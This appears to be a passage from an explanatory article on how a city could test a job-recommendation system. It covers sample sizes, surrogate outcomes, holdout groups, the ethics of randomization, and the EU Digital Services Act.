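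The city should publish its main outcome and method of analysis before the trial starts. The working group reported by Bauer and colleagues wants journals to go further and accept "registered reports". Reviewers assess the design before the researchers collect any data, and the journal normally commits to publishing the study if they follow the plan. Reviewers can then catch flaws while they are still easy to fix, and researchers can't switch to an outcome that looks better if the results for the first are disappointing.

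### How many people does a trial need?

The usual target is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, using a 5% significance test. For two groups of equal size, and an effect of d standard deviations, the standard formula is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Because d is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of people. The table gives the numbers for several effects when individuals are randomized.

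| Effect to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.10 standard deviations | 1,570 |
| 0.03 standard deviations | 17,400 |
| Employment rises from 41% to 43% | 9,600 |
| Employment rises from 50% to 50.3% | 436,000 |

Polarization fell by about 0.03 standard deviations in the six-month feed experiment. That study needed fewer people than the table suggests because it also surveyed participants at the start. If people's first and last answers have a correlation of r, adjusting for the first multiplies the number of people needed by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.7, that number falls from 17,400 to about 8,900.

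The city's 20,000 users would be just enough to detect a rise of 2 percentage points in one year. Randomizing markets could double the number of people needed, and the trial would then take about two years. The effect in the last row of the table is roughly the one found in Sweden, and detecting it would take more than 40 years' worth of the city's job-seekers. One city therefore can't conclude from a null result that its recommender has no effect. It can report the range of effects consistent with its data and pool its results with those of other cities. Bauer and colleagues similarly recommend combining long-term studies, which requires researchers to agree on what to measure.

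Counting hires at recommended vacancies would not avoid the problem, because such hires are rare. In the second Vadore experiment, the system based on search criteria led to about 0.42 hires per 10,000 recommendations. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 560,000 recommendations per group, or 56,000 people with ten each. If hires were ten times as common, about 56,000 recommendations per group would be enough. Both figures treat recommendations as independent. Someone who takes one job is unlikely to take another from the same list, so a careful calculation would also account for which recommendations went to the same person.

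When Stray and colleagues announced the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, they estimated that testing one ranker would cost about $50,000. This would cover recruiting and paying about 1,500 people, enough to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. At the same price per person, a group of 17,400 would cost about $580,000, and adding a control group of equal size would double that.

People also drop out of surveys. In the experiment that followed, Stray and colleagues received 16,823 responses to the first survey and 3,739 to the last. They found no sign that people dropped out of some groups more than others, but a smaller sample still gives less precise results.

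A job board can avoid much of this expense. It already has users, and official employment records include people who would never answer a survey. The city would mostly pay for staff time and secure access to the records, but it would have to wait a long time for results.

### Can a short-term measure stand in for unemployment?

The wait makes it tempting to use something the city can measure sooner, such as the number of applications each person sends in the first month. A short-term measure that stands in for a later outcome is called a surrogate outcome. Write S for applications and Y for weeks out of work over the year. For S to predict the recommender's effect on average unemployment, this condition should hold:

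average of Y, given S and the type of list = average of Y, given S

Among people who send the same number of applications, average unemployment should not depend on which list they received. The relation between applications (S) and unemployment (Y) in the city's past records must also hold during the trial. A correlation between applications and employment isn't enough, because motivated people may apply more and also find work faster for other reasons.

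Suppose that, in past records, people who sent 5 applications in the first month were out of work for an average of 30 weeks, and each additional application was associated with one week less out of work. The table shows two ways the prediction could fail.

| List | Applications in the first month | Predicted weeks out of work | Actual weeks out of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old list | 5 | 30 | 30 |
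| New list that prompts extra applications for unsuitable jobs | 7 | 28 | 30 |
| New list that directs applications to better-matched jobs | 5 | 30 | 27 |

Counting applications makes the useless list look good and the useful one look ineffective. This surrogate doesn't measure how often applications succeed, which both new lists change.

*Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (2026) reports a randomized experiment that illustrates both kinds of failure. Motivational support for pessimistic job-seekers changed how they searched, much as the researchers had predicted, but didn't measurably improve their chances of finding work. The paper also reports employment gains that did not come through the behaviour the support was meant to change. Those gains came with more fixed-term contracts, which a count of people in work would not show.

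Burke and colleagues face the same difficulty with a proposed measure for musicians. It is the number of people outside an artist's existing audience who are recommended one of the artist's songs and play it to the end, divided by the size of that audience. Burke and colleagues acknowledge that a high score doesn't necessarily mean the audience is growing.

A surrogate can also stop working once people try to improve it. If the city rewards its developers for increasing the number of applications, they might add a button that applies for ten jobs at once. Applications would rise sharply, but employers would probably start to ignore them.

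The Dagstuhl working group still considers short-term measures more practical than running every test for longer, provided that researchers periodically compare them with the long-term goal. For the job board, employment after three months would be a better surrogate than applications because it reflects whether applications succeeded. However, it would count a job that ended in the fourth month as a success. The best check would be a set of past trials in which researchers had measured both the surrogate and unemployment over a full year.

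### Keeping a comparison group after the launch

If the city gave the new recommender to everyone after a successful trial, it would have no way to tell whether a later fall in unemployment came from the recommender or from a stronger economy. Stray, Halevy and colleagues include "holdback tests" in their account of how companies launch a change. In these tests, a holdback (or holdout) group keeps the old version so that the company can continue measuring the difference.

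Effects can also change over time as users adapt to a new recommender, which may take three to six months, or as the economy changes. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026) tested GeoMatch, software that recommends which Swiss canton a refugee household should live in. The main outcome, chosen in advance, was the share of months that adults were employed over their first three years.

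Employment rose overall, but the effects were indistinguishable from zero for the groups placed in 2020 and 2021, during the pandemic, and clearly positive for those placed in 2022 and 2023. The estimated gap between the two periods was 4.6 percentage points, although the evidence for it was weaker without adjusting for people's characteristics (p = 0.070). Officials who judged the software only on its first two years might have abandoned it.

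The job board should hold back whole markets, for the same reason that it should randomize them. In the earlier notation, where the number is the share of other people with the new recommender, the two comparisons are:

holding back scattered individuals = Y(new, 1) − Y(old, 1)

what the city wants to know = Y(new, 1) − Y(old, 0)

Scattered individuals with the old list would be competing against a city of people with the new one. They might do worse than before the launch, which would make the recommender look better than it is.

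A small holdout is also imprecise. If the city kept 5% of its users on the old list, it would compare 1,000 people a year with 19,000. Even if outcomes for people in the same market were independent, the city could reliably detect only differences in employment of about 4.5 percentage points or more after one year, and about 2.2 points or more after four. At first, the holdout would therefore be useful mainly for detecting large harms.

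To measure change, the measurements have to stay the same throughout, as the Dagstuhl group points out. Stray, Halevy and colleagues also recommend numerical limits on how far later changes to a product may reduce a chosen metric, so that another team doesn't undo the improvement by accident.

### Is it fair to experiment on job-seekers?

People in the control group would keep the service they already have, but they would miss out on help if the recommender works. The city doesn't yet know whether it works, and giving an untested recommender to everyone also puts people at risk, with no comparison group to reveal any harm. The case for a trial is weaker if good evidence of a benefit already exists, and the city should end a holdout once the results are clear.

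Public agencies sometimes assign help at random. Rhode Island's labour department used a weekly draw to decide which unemployment benefit claimants would enter a job-search guidance programme. According to *Evaluating the Impact of Rhode Island's Self-Sustaining Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment* (2026), the original plan was to give every claimant a random number and select the 150 people with the highest numbers. When a programme has limited places, a draw is at least as fair as serving whoever comes first.

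Participants in the feed experiment agreed to take part. Consent is harder to get when a city randomizes whole markets, because the trial affects people who never visit its site and the city can't ask all of them. The city could seek approval from an ethics board, announce the trial publicly, let users switch back to the old list, and set a level of harm at which it would stop. If many users switched back, the estimated effect would be smaller, but the city could still compare the markets as it originally assigned them.

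### What the Digital Services Act requires

A city can experiment on its own job board, but outside researchers can't change the ranking on a large social platform without the company's help. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge avoided this problem by using a browser extension, but it could reorder only a limited number of the posts that each platform had already selected. Stray, Halevy and colleagues report that companies object to outside audits, citing privacy, security, intellectual property and cost. The researchers also doubt that sharing data would be enough. For example, data on existing users can't easily show whether social media makes people depressed or depressed people use it more. Experiments on the platforms may therefore be the only reliable method.

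The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess each year whether their services spread illegal content or harm fundamental rights, public health, children, public debate or elections. They must reduce the risks they find, for example by changing their recommenders, and undergo yearly audits of whether they have met these duties. The Act also requires platforms to disclose the "main parameters" of their recommenders. Stray, Halevy and colleagues object that nobody knows what counts as a main parameter in a system with hundreds of interacting parts.

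The Act lists risks to assess but doesn't prescribe a metric for polarization, an acceptable level of it or a randomized trial. One reason for this flexibility is that no single set of metrics would suit a video site, a shop and a social network. But an auditor could then confirm that a platform had carried out its assessment even if no one had measured the recommender's effect on public debate. A city job board is far too small for these duties to apply.

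### Who decides which outcomes count?

The hardest objection is that people disagree about what a recommender should achieve. Employers may want vacancies filled quickly, while job-seekers may prefer to wait for better pay. Stray, Halevy and colleagues begin their procedure after someone has chosen which value to promote, and list that choice as an open problem. Burke and colleagues offer ways to consult people and combine their goals, but also leave open who has the final say.

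Stray, Halevy and colleagues cite a project in which representatives of the people affected helped to define how a recommender would match surplus supermarket food with volunteer drivers and local food banks. A city could likewise ask a panel of job-seekers, employers and advisers to set the weight on unemployment among the over-50s. The panel might not agree, and its members might not be typical of the groups they represent. The city can reduce the damage from a poor choice by publishing the recommender's effect on each group separately, so that anyone who prefers a different weight can redo the calculation with it.
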